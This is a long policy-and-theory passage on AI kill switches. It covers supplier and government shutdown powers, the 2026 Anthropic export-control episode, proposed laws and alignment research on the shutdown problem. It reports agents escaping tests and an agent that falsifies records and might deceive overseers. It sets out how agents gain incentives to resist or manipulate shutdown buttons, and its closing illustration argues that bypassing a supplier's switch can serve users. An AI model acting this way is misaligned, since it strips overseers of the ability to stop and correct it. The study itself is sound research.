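Suppliers might eventually be able to check more. Heim and colleagues suggest "confidential computing", in which special hardware keeps data encrypted while a program uses it and can prove which program is running. With more research, a model provider might use this to prove that it had run an agreed safety test without showing the supplier its weights or its customers' messages. A contract could then make a missing test, rather than harm, the trigger for withdrawing compute. But a model can pass a test and still do harm later, and a dishonest customer might disguise one kind of job as another.

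Closer monitoring would also expose Anthropic's plans to competitors. Forlini reports Anthropic's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might "gain insight" into its compute needs and use that knowledge to compete against it. The same worry applies to SpaceX, which owns the developer of Grok. Data showing that Anthropic had started a huge training run would help SpaceX watch for danger, but it would also help SpaceX predict when the next Claude would be released.

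### The Pentagon's fear of a kill switch

In 2026 the US Defense Department argued in court that Anthropic might have a kill switch over the military. The department had been using Claude on its classified systems, but Anthropic would not agree to its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In early March the department designated the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

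Government lawyers argued in filings that month that Anthropic might disable Claude or change how it behaved before or during a military operation if the company thought the military had crossed one of its red lines.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's business with governments, said in a sworn declaration that the company could not do this. He wrote that there was no back door or remote kill switch, and that Anthropic's staff could not log in to the military's systems. The company could update the model there only if the government and its cloud supplier, Amazon, approved, and it could not see what military users typed.

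On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the designation. She found that Anthropic's open insistence on limits to how the military used Claude gave no legitimate basis for inferring that the company might become a saboteur. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation the department had made under a different law.

Ramasamy's answer is technically plausible. Weights do not change by themselves, so a customer that controls both the machines and the updates can keep running the same version indefinitely. The military would still depend on Anthropic for new models and for fixes to the current one, which Anthropic could refuse to supply. The government might also struggle to detect a harmful change hidden in an update by testing it. But neither a refusal nor a hidden change would let Anthropic switch Claude off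 in the middle of an operation.

The same isolation would be a problem if Claude turned out to be dangerous. Anthropic could withdraw the model from its own service within hours, but it would have to ask the Defense Department to stop using its copy. SpaceX could not stop that copy by reclaiming chips in Memphis. A customer cannot be fully protected from a model provider's interference if the provider can reliably stop the model in an emergency.

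### What customers lose and how they can prepare

Most customers have much less protection than the military. They send each request to Claude over the internet, and if no response comes back, their own products may stop working. Rijo reports that by the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous 12 months, and about 250 had each brought in more than $10 million. Many businesses also build Claude into products they sell, so a person could lose a service without knowing it depended on Claude.

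The damage would depend on what the customer used Claude for. A law firm that used it to summarise documents would fall behind. A company that had replaced all its customer-service staff with Claude might be unable to answer anyone. Software developers could lose unfinished work, and an AI agent that stopped halfway through moving a company's records might leave some in the old system and some in the new one.

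McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, advises organisations to plan for a shutdown. The right plan depends on whether the customer loses the compute or the model. If SpaceX reclaimed its chips, a customer with a second account for Claude at Amazon, Google or Microsoft might be able to carry on, although those clouds would also be busier than usual. If Anthropic withdrew the model everywhere, that account would be useless. The customer would need another company's model, tested in advance because instructions that work well with Claude may work badly with a different model.

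A backup from another company may not be available when many customers need it at once. If Anthropic suddenly lost a third of its capacity, many of its customers would try to move to OpenAI or Google on the same day, and those companies might have to ration their services. A customer could reserve capacity with them, but would pay for it even if it was never used.

For work that cannot stop, a customer can keep on its own machines an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. It would probably be weaker than the best version of Claude, but no supplier or model provider could withdraw it remotely. Some work also needs people who know how to do it without AI. Hospitals keep paper forms for when their computers fail, and a hospital that used Claude to sort urgent referrals would need staff who could still sort them by hand.

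Agents should save their progress outside the model provider's systems and make changes in small steps that someone can undo. The easiest way to test these precautions is to block Claude for an afternoon when nothing important depends on it and see what breaks.

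## Shutdown powers held by governments

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic withdrew its two most powerful models from every customer at once because of a letter from the US Commerce Department. No supplier took back any chips, and Anthropic's other Claude models kept running.

A regulatory shutdown power is a government's legal authority to make a company stop or restrict an AI system. It has a legal source, a trigger, a decision-maker, a procedure, a means of review and a penalty for disobedience. A supplier's contractual right to shut down a model has much the same parts, but the supplier and its customer choose them.

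| Part | Regulatory shutdown power | Supplier's contractual right |
|---|---|---|
| Legal source | A statute, or a rule or order based on one | The signed agreement |
| Trigger | A danger or breach that the law describes | Whatever the contract names, or nothing at all |
| Decision-maker | A minister, an agency or a court | The supplier's managers |
| Procedure | Notice, evidence and a hearing, though officials can often skip these in an emergency | The contract's notice and cure periods |
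| Review | A court asks whether officials had the power and used it properly | A court or arbitrator asks whether the contract allowed the shutdown |
| Penalty for disobeying | Fines, and sometimes prosecution | None needed, because the supplier turns off its own machines |

Governments need penalties to enforce shutdown orders because they rarely own the machines and must rely on someone else to act. But a government order can cover more copies of a model than a single supplier can shut down, because it can apply to every copy the model provider controls, in any supplier's data centre.

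### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

On 9 June, Anthropic announced Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the version for the general public. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence before letting any foreign person use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

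Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it disabled both models for everyone. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A reclaim by SpaceX would have almost the opposite effect, taking chips away but leaving every Claude model available on other suppliers' machines.

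Export controls restrict what companies may send abroad, including software and technical knowledge. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, an unpublished notice telling a single company that it needs a licence for something the published rules do not restrict. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department had often sent such letters to stop chips and chip-making equipment from reaching particular Chinese buyers.

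The letter cited section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also cited section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

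Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get past its safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The model found a few minor, known flaws, which Anthropic said other public models could also find. But according to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, the method let the model find unknown flaws and write working code to exploit them. The department did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not tell which account was more accurate.

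On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. It had been unavailable for about 19 days. Fox Business reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that it was unclear what changes or assurances had satisfied officials.

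Amazon, one of Anthropic's suppliers, may have helped prompt the letter. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns about the models' safeguards with the White House before it was sent. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, declined to confirm or deny this. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. If the *Journal* was right, Jassy acted against Amazon's short-term interests, because Amazon sells Claude and owns a large stake in Anthropic. Amazon's shares give it no vote on withdrawing a model, but a supplier can still try to persuade the government to force a withdrawal.

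### Whether the letter was lawful

Mayer Brown's lawyers called several parts of the department's reasoning novel. The department had written controls for a model's weights, but never for the model itself. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Kessler's bureau had said that remote access to software is not an export if the user never receives the code. A bill before Congress would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked this power.

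The choice of countries was also odd, because the letter covered every foreigner, while the regulation on military intelligence covers a short list of countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern. The objection about remote access is probably the strongest, since nearly all of Claude's users reach it remotely and never receive the weights.

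Legion LegalTech, an American company that employed developers in Canada and was building legal software on Fable 5, sued the government in June after losing access to the model. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports the company's claim that the directive exceeded the export-control statute. Legion had a contract with Anthropic but did not blame it. TechRadar's *Way out of line* quotes the complaint as saying that Anthropic acted "under threat of enforcement consequences". The department lifted the controls about a week after the suit became public, which may have left the judge with little to decide.

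### A voluntary framework backed by a threat

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting AI developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. On 26 June, however, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to. The administration approved a broad launch about two weeks later.

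Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that, in practice, developers now need the government's permission. OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler similarly told lawmakers at the July hearing that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need to restrict a model quickly. He objects mainly to the secrecy. The administration reportedly finished the details of its framework in August but would not publish them. Conner points out that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor, perhaps one the president's family had invested in, and the public would not know why. He wants Congress to require disclosure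 and court review, and perhaps to give itself the power to overrule a restriction.

Kessler said that other departments had not reviewed the letter as they would a licence application, and that the law did not require them to. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic was already in court against the Defense Department, and Just Security noted speculation that the administration was singling the company out.

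Anthropic did not object to shutdown powers in general. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute, through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Commerce action had a decision-maker and, arguably, a legal source, but its trigger was secret and Anthropic had no chance to answer the evidence before the models went offline.

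### The AI Kill Switch Act

American lawmakers have since proposed shutdown powers designed for AI. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. These questions are a good test of any proposal, public or private. Musk's claim about Anthropic is precise only about what would be shut off.

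Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment. One had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

A proposed bipartisan bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to slow, suspend or shut down a model, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Developers would have to maintain the technical ability to comply. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* reports that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from a sufficiently large model, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an order.

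Accounts differ on when the department could act. Tom's Hardware describes a power that applies when a model causes catastrophic harm. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, describes a power that applies to systems that could cause such harm. The difference may only be loose wording, but a switch that officials could use only after a catastrophe would be much less useful.

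The fine may also be too small. Anthropic spent about $107 million a day on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than five times the maximum penalty. A company that size could afford to ignore an order for weeks while it argued in court, although its customers and staff might not tolerate that.

The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* raised a different objection, that the Trump administration would decide when to use the power. A statute would at least define the power in public, unlike a private letter. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

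### California's executive order N-9-26

Governor Gavin Newsom signed State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. It created no kill switch. Instead, it gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes to California's AI safety laws, after assessing whether they were technically feasible and likely to work. Newsom asked about four possible requirements in particular:

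- large developers would have independent inspectors on site to carry out regular audits;
- independent inspectors would verify the safety documents that developers already have to file;
- developers would create a "kill switch" for their most advanced models, and inspectors would keep checking that it worked;
- developers would have to report a wider range of incidents in which they lost control of an AI.

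The order also set 2027 deadlines for implementing two new laws on AI inspectors and auditors. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, linked the order to recent cyberattacks by AI agents that had escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill with some of the same ideas.

The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. Four outside experts advised on them, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, who works on AI alignment and law, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), companies would need independently verified plans for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also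 limit AI systems that design their own successors.

Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters report, adds that the power would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong, so the model provider would get the first chance to act. Companies would also have to report the most serious incidents within 48 hours rather than 15 days, which would give officials earlier notice of systems they may need to stop.

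None of this is law yet. California legislators can propose bills when they return to the state capital on 7 December. Xavier Becerra, who won the November election to succeed Newsom, has promised to move quickly on "real shutdown authority". A bill would have to specify who gives the shutdown order, what evidence they need and which court hears appeals. California would be well placed to enforce such a law because it could serve orders on many developers within the state, even if their chips are elsewhere. According to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are based there.

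### The European Commission's recall power

The European Union's AI Act already has most of these parts. It covers "general-purpose" models like Claude, which can do many kinds of tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces those rules through its AI Office.

Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a provider to meet its legal duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems. Withdrawing a system stops companies from supplying it to anyone new, while recalling it means getting it back from the businesses that use it or disabling it for them.

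The act calls these measures requests, but a provider that ignores one faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before the Commission can ask for measures to reduce a risk, it must evaluate the model and find a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU. The Commission has a lot of discretion to request a withdrawal or recall, because Article 93 requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate".

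The procedure somewhat limits the Commission's discretion. The Commission must give reasons and normally has to hear from the provider first, unless the matter is too urgent. The AI Office can start with a "structured dialogue", and the Commission can accept binding promises from the provider instead of using its other powers. EU courts can review the Commission's decisions. Anthropic had none of these safeguards before it shut down Fable 5, though a process with so many steps would be slow in an emergency.

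A recall would apply only in the EU, so Anthropic could keep selling the same model in the United States. Limiting a recall to Europe would also be much easier than limiting the Commerce letter to foreigners was, because a provider can usually tell which country a request comes from but not the user's nationality. A recall would have little effect on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

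The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Britain's refusal

On 14 September 2026, the technology site TechRadar reported that the UK government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch (Hale, 2026, *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*). The reason given in the headline was that Britain would still be "steamrolled by the super intelligences created in the US".

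The argument is partly right. A British minister could not turn off chips in Memphis, and a dangerous American system could do harm in Britain over the internet. But Britain could stop a company from selling a model to British customers and shut down data centres on its own territory. The EU also depends heavily on American AI, yet it gave itself the power to keep models off its market. The argument is a stronger case against relying on a British switch than against having one.

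### Cutting off the electricity

If a company will not or cannot stop an AI system, a government might try to cut power to the data centre running it. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University paper of 28 October, concludes that neither federal nor state officials could now do this quickly and legally. The paper addresses loss of control, in which people can no longer adequately restrain an AI that acts on its own.

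Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses in six steps. The first is noticing the problem, and the middle ones shut down the network connection, the model or the data centre. Cutting the building off from the electricity grid comes last because it is the least precise and most costly response.

In their main example, a medium-sized company licenses an advanced model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent on rented machines. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees. It creates extra logins for itself and gives its owner false records. The model's developer cannot switch the agent off, because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines.

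The data centre's operator could still shut the agent down, but might be unwilling or impossible to reach, or the agent might have compromised the operator's systems too. Colgan and colleagues think a court order would then be the most realistic route, though it would take time.

They identify five ways a shutdown order could fail. One is that officials may not be able to find the agent. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so an agent could be in one of many small data centres that attract little attention. Another is that the data centre may have backup power. In two recent events, data centres lost their connection to the grid and kept running on their own supply. Even if an official persuaded a utility to cut the power, the agent might therefore keep running for some time.

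Other failure modes are legal and institutional. Officials may not know who has the authority to order a disconnection, or may disagree about whether the situation is serious enough. A capable AI system could make this worse by deceiving or threatening the people who have to decide. Cutting the internet instead would require officials to reach many private companies and block every route into the building, under laws the paper describes as unsuitable, untested or both.

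Colgan and colleagues exclude agents that can copy themselves to other machines faster than officials can issue an order, because cutting the power would probably not stop them. They also say that current policy proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it. This is a fair criticism of the AI Kill Switch Act, which relies on the developer being able to stop its own model, because the developer in the hacking example cannot do so.

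### Making the supplier hold the switch

A government can share control over shutdowns with compute suppliers by requiring them to be able to shut down their customers' systems. The government decides when suppliers must act, and the suppliers, which have the machines, carry out the shutdown.

In 2024, California nearly adopted the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". The bill applied mainly to models that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost over $100 million to train.

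A separate section covered computing clusters, meaning networked machines capable of at least 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second. If a customer rented enough capacity to train one of these models, the operator had to check who the customer was and whether it intended to train one. The operator also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. Operators that broke these rules could be fined up to $10 million for a set of related violations.

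Colossus 1 is large enough to have qualified. If each of its 220,000 GPUs can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, the site can do about 2.2 × 10<sup>20</sup>, more than twice the threshold. SpaceX might have argued that a California law could not bind a data centre in Tennessee.

SB 1047 would have required an operator to have a switch but had no rules on when to use it, so contracts would still have affected its use. CoreWeave, for example, would have had to build the shutdown capability, but its agreement with OpenAI would have prevented it from shutting down a model over harm to other people until a court or regulator made a binding demand. California's attorney general could have asked a judge for an order, the slow route that Colgan and colleagues describe.

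Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), this law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. It does not require a shutdown switch from developers or compute suppliers. Newsom's 2026 order revived the idea of a switch for developers, but not SB 1047's section on computing clusters.

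Heim and colleagues had proposed a broader arrangement a few months before the veto. Compute suppliers would protect AI systems from theft and attack, keep records of who uses large amounts of compute, verify what customers do with it, and enforce the rules. They could enforce the rules by refusing to run an unlicensed model or by disabling one that was out of control.

Other industries already work like this. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and banks keep records and block illegal payments. A bank can see the payment it is blocking, but a compute supplier would usually need a regulator or court to tell it that a model had done harm.

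Heim and colleagues also warned that customers could move their work to countries with weaker rules, so a scheme would eventually have to be international. The scheme could put American cloud companies at a disadvantage abroad, particularly with governments that did not want the United States to learn how they used AI.

Heim and colleagues' plan for the United States built on President Biden's 2023 executive order, under which cloud companies were to identify foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. The plan would extend these rules to domestic customers, then add verification and enforcement. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes. When his administration wanted to stop Fable 5 in 2026, it wrote to Anthropic, the model provider.

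A duty on suppliers could fill the gap in the Brown paper's example, where only the data-centre operator can still stop the agent. But SB 1047 would probably not have covered that operator, because its section on computing clusters applied to customers with enough compute to train a huge model, and the agent needs only enough to run one. A law that covered the agent would have to include far more data centres, many of them much smaller.

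## The shutdown problem in alignment theory

Contracts and statutes decide who may stop an AI system, while the shutdown problem concerns the system's own incentives. An agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions in pursuit of a goal, may have a reason to resist being stopped, whether by a supplier, a regulator or its own developer.

Most software has no reason to resist being shut down. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing AI from Google DeepMind that has no information about people being able to turn it off and no means of stopping them. The problem arises with agents that have both. When theorists say that such an agent "wants" or "prefers" something, they are describing how it chooses, not what it feels.

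### Why paying an agent to accept shutdown backfires

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. The agent must not deceive or manipulate the programmers. It should also repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it, and ensure that any new agents it builds also shut down when the button is pressed.

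By default, an agent pursuing a goal has reason to resist being shut down, because almost any goal is easier to achieve by staying switched on. Thornley quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on this point: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent that has a goal and understands that shutdown would get in the way has this reason even without a survival instinct.

An obvious remedy is to reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, but Soares and colleagues proved that the size of the reward can give the agent a reason to manipulate its programmers. Suppose an agent expects 100 units of utility, the measure of how well it achieves its goal, if it keeps working. Its programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can mislead them to cut that chance to 10%, or provoke them to raise it to 90%. Either trick lowers its utility by one unit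 if it ends up working. The table shows the agent's expected utility for each choice.

| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | **80** | 95.1 | 63.9 |
| 100 | **100** | 99.1 | 99.9 |
| 140 | **120** | 103.1 | 135.9 |

With a reward of 60, the agent does best by preventing the button press, and with 140, by causing it. In the second case, an agent that could not reach the button might deliberately do something harmful so that its programmers would press it. Only a reward of 100 makes leaving the button alone the best choice, because the agent then expects the same reward whether or not anyone presses it.

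That balance is hard to keep, because a reward that was once right becomes too small if the agent's prospects improve. Soares and colleagues therefore examined Stuart Armstrong's "utility indifference" method, which keeps adjusting the reward to match what the agent would expect if nobody pressed the button. They found two faults in their version of it.

One problem is that the agent will make no effort to keep the button working. The adjustment compensates it for any loss if someone presses the button, so it has no reason to prepare for that case. For example, an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site will leave out the code that makes the machines obey the button if that saves the slightest effort.

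The other fault is that the adjustment can reward the agent for arranging its own shutdown after bad outcomes. Suppose the agent gets 10 units if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5 units. But it could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent would expect 10 units in the unpressed case, and the adjustment would credit it with 10 in the pressed case as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't change the odds of heads. In a more serious setting, it might take wild gambles and arrange to have itself shut down whenever they failed.

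Soares and colleagues also rejected penalties for deceiving the programmers or blocking the button. A penalty leaves the original incentive in place, so the agent has reason to look for a method the penalty does not cover.

Some researchers have proposed making AI safer by giving it a desire to be shut down. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AI whose only final goal is to be shut down. If it gained a dangerous ability, it would probably use that ability to turn itself off, which would alert its developers. They argue that the risk of it manipulating people into pressing the shutdown button is manageable. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) suggests adding a shutdown goal as a failsafe on top of other safety methods, and making the button easy to reach for an AI that becomes able to get around its restrictions.

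### Thornley's three theorems

The aim is an agent that shuts down when its shutdown button is pressed, does not interfere with the button, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Soares and colleagues studied this problem for agents that maximise expected utility, and Thornley proved similar results for a wider class of agents.

In the setting for the First Theorem, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. Its choice affects only the chance of a press, not what happens afterwards. The theorem assumes six things about the agent:

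- Its preference between two options does not depend on which other options are available.
- It predicts what it would do at the next step and uses the prediction to evaluate its actions now.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tried to manipulate the button.
- It is indifferent between gambles that differ only in how they divide probability among outcomes it ranks equally.
- If it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
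- It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a gamble between them with a higher chance of X.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen without a press, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

An agent could escape this result by having no preference about the button. The Second Theorem makes that unlikely for a useful agent. It keeps the first and fifth conditions and adds completeness, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If the agent has no preference between X and Y, it must then prefer any option better than one of them to the other as well, and must also rank any option worse than one of them below the other.

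Thornley's example is an agent that can discover zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one, and prefers more facts to fewer within each length. Under the theorem's conditions, the agent can lack a preference in at most six of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one. In the other pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a reason to care how long it runs, which the button controls.

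The Third Theorem addresses the objection that manipulating a button takes time and effort. It assumes completeness, the first and fifth conditions, and that the agent is indifferent between histories with the same utility at every step and the same shutdown time. It also assumes that the agent has some patience, meaning that it will give up utility now for enough extra later and will refuse a gain now if it would lose enough later. In cases where the agent is patient in this way, it will give up utility at an earlier step to prevent or cause a later button press. The more patient it is, the more it will give up. Under Thornley's assumptions, an agent that would rather find 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today would sacrifice today's 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding tomorrow's 101.

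These theorems show that a developer who wants to rule out resistance to shutdown must build an agent that breaks at least one of the theorems' conditions. They do not prove that every capable AI will resist. The natural choice is to train the agent to dislike interfering with the shutdown button. Thornley doubts that this would be enough, because the agent might learn to avoid only the forms of interference its trainers had thought of, or might interfere despite its dislike when the stakes were high enough.

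Thornley has since explored dropping completeness, so that the agent has preferences only between lives of the same length. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, describes tests of this idea by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in simple grid worlds. Ordinary agents often learned to press a button that lengthened the game so they could collect more coins. The specially trained agents chose at random between short and long games, and collected nearly as many coins as possible in either.

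Thorstad objects that such an agent would keep choosing at random even if the longer game offered far more coins. This is a drawback for a company that wants useful agents, but it is hard to avoid, because an agent that preferred the longer game for its extra coins would have a reason to keep itself running.

Thorstad also argues that the First Theorem has little bearing on catastrophes, because it leaves out what an agent can learn from a request to stop. A dog may want to eat what it finds on a walk and still drop it when its owner tells it to. Similarly, an agent that cares about people could take an urgent request as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. The argument is persuasive for agents that largely share people's aims. But people most need a switch for agents that don't, and those agents might understand the request and still ignore it.

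### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models mathematically the idea that pressing the off switch carries information. A robot is considering an action. Its goal is to do what is best for a particular human, but it is unsure whether the action would benefit her. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, turn itself off, or defer by proposing the action and letting her either allow it or switch the robot off.

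Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 40% chance of being worth −10, and she knows which it is.

| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Turn itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the human | +10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the human is rational, a robot that defers to her never does worse than it would under the alternatives, because she blocks the action only when it would hurt her. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad.

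The result depends on several assumptions. The robot's objective must be to satisfy the human's preferences, and it must be uncertain what they are. The human must know what the action is worth to her and choose accordingly. Asking her must have no downside. The game must be played only once, and her decision must be the robot's only source of information about her preferences.

The incentive to defer shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it were 99% sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 9.8 and deferring to a human who never erred would be worth 9.9. Deferring would become the worse option if she erred more than 1% of the time, compared with 40% in the original example. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes ignore the switch. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler turn it off on the motorway.

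Later work has weakened other assumptions. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that a robot might misunderstand the human's answer, and that some reasonable ways of making decisions under uncertainty lead an agent to avoid information. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a robot with a 10% chance of starting with a programming mistake, a sign error in its account of what people value. A robot with this error ignores the instruction to shut down, because nothing the human does can reveal the error to it. This is a serious weakness, since developers want an off switch mainly for cases where they have made a mistake.

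Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the human and the AI different information. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI has code that suits one version or the other, again with equal probability, and only the AI knows which. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth 0.

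| Her computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human should refuse on version 1.0, where the code does harm on average, and agree on version 2.0, which gives an average result of 1. If the AI instead runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average rises to 1.75. The AI then bypasses her in half of all cases, even though she is perfectly rational and they want exactly the same thing.

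The AI can always defer to the human without loss if the human has all of the AI's information, and it never needs to defer if it has all of the human's. Between those extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. Full communication would solve the problem, but an advanced AI might have far more information than it could explain in the time available.

### When the switch belongs to a supplier

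In all these versions of the game, the AI is trying to serve the interests of the person who holds the switch. A compute supplier's position is different, as a small change to the first example shows. The modified example is this report's own illustration, not a published result.

The action still has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, now to the people who use the system. The agent wants what is best for them. With probability *q*, the supplier stops the system for commercial reasons, whatever the action is worth. Otherwise, it behaves like the well-informed human and stops only bad actions. The value of deferring is now:

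*q* × 0 + (1 − *q*) × 6 = 6(1 − *q*)

Deferring is worth 4.5 if *q* is one quarter and 3 if *q* is one half, both more than the 2 from acting at once. If *q* exceeds two thirds, deferring is worth less than 2, and the agent does better for its users by bypassing the switch.

This is because a stop now carries less information. With the original human, a stop proved that the action was bad. If the supplier has a one-half chance of acting commercially, a stopped action has about a 57% chance of being bad. If the supplier's chance of acting commercially is two thirds, a stopped action is equally likely to be good or bad, and above two thirds it is more likely to be good.

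For a more confident agent, bypassing the switch becomes the better choice at a much lower probability of a commercial stop. If the agent were 99% sure that the action was good, a probability of just over 1% would be enough.

The original game assumes that the holder of the switch wants what the system's beneficiaries want, but a commercial supplier may not. The toddler in the car has the right interests but poor judgement, whereas a supplier may have excellent judgement and know that the system is doing good, but still want its chips back. Better information would not help. Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, observed that the original game works because the AI's interests mirror those of the person holding the switch, so there is no conflict between them. A commercial supplier reintroduces that conflict, even if the AI is perfectly loyal to its users.

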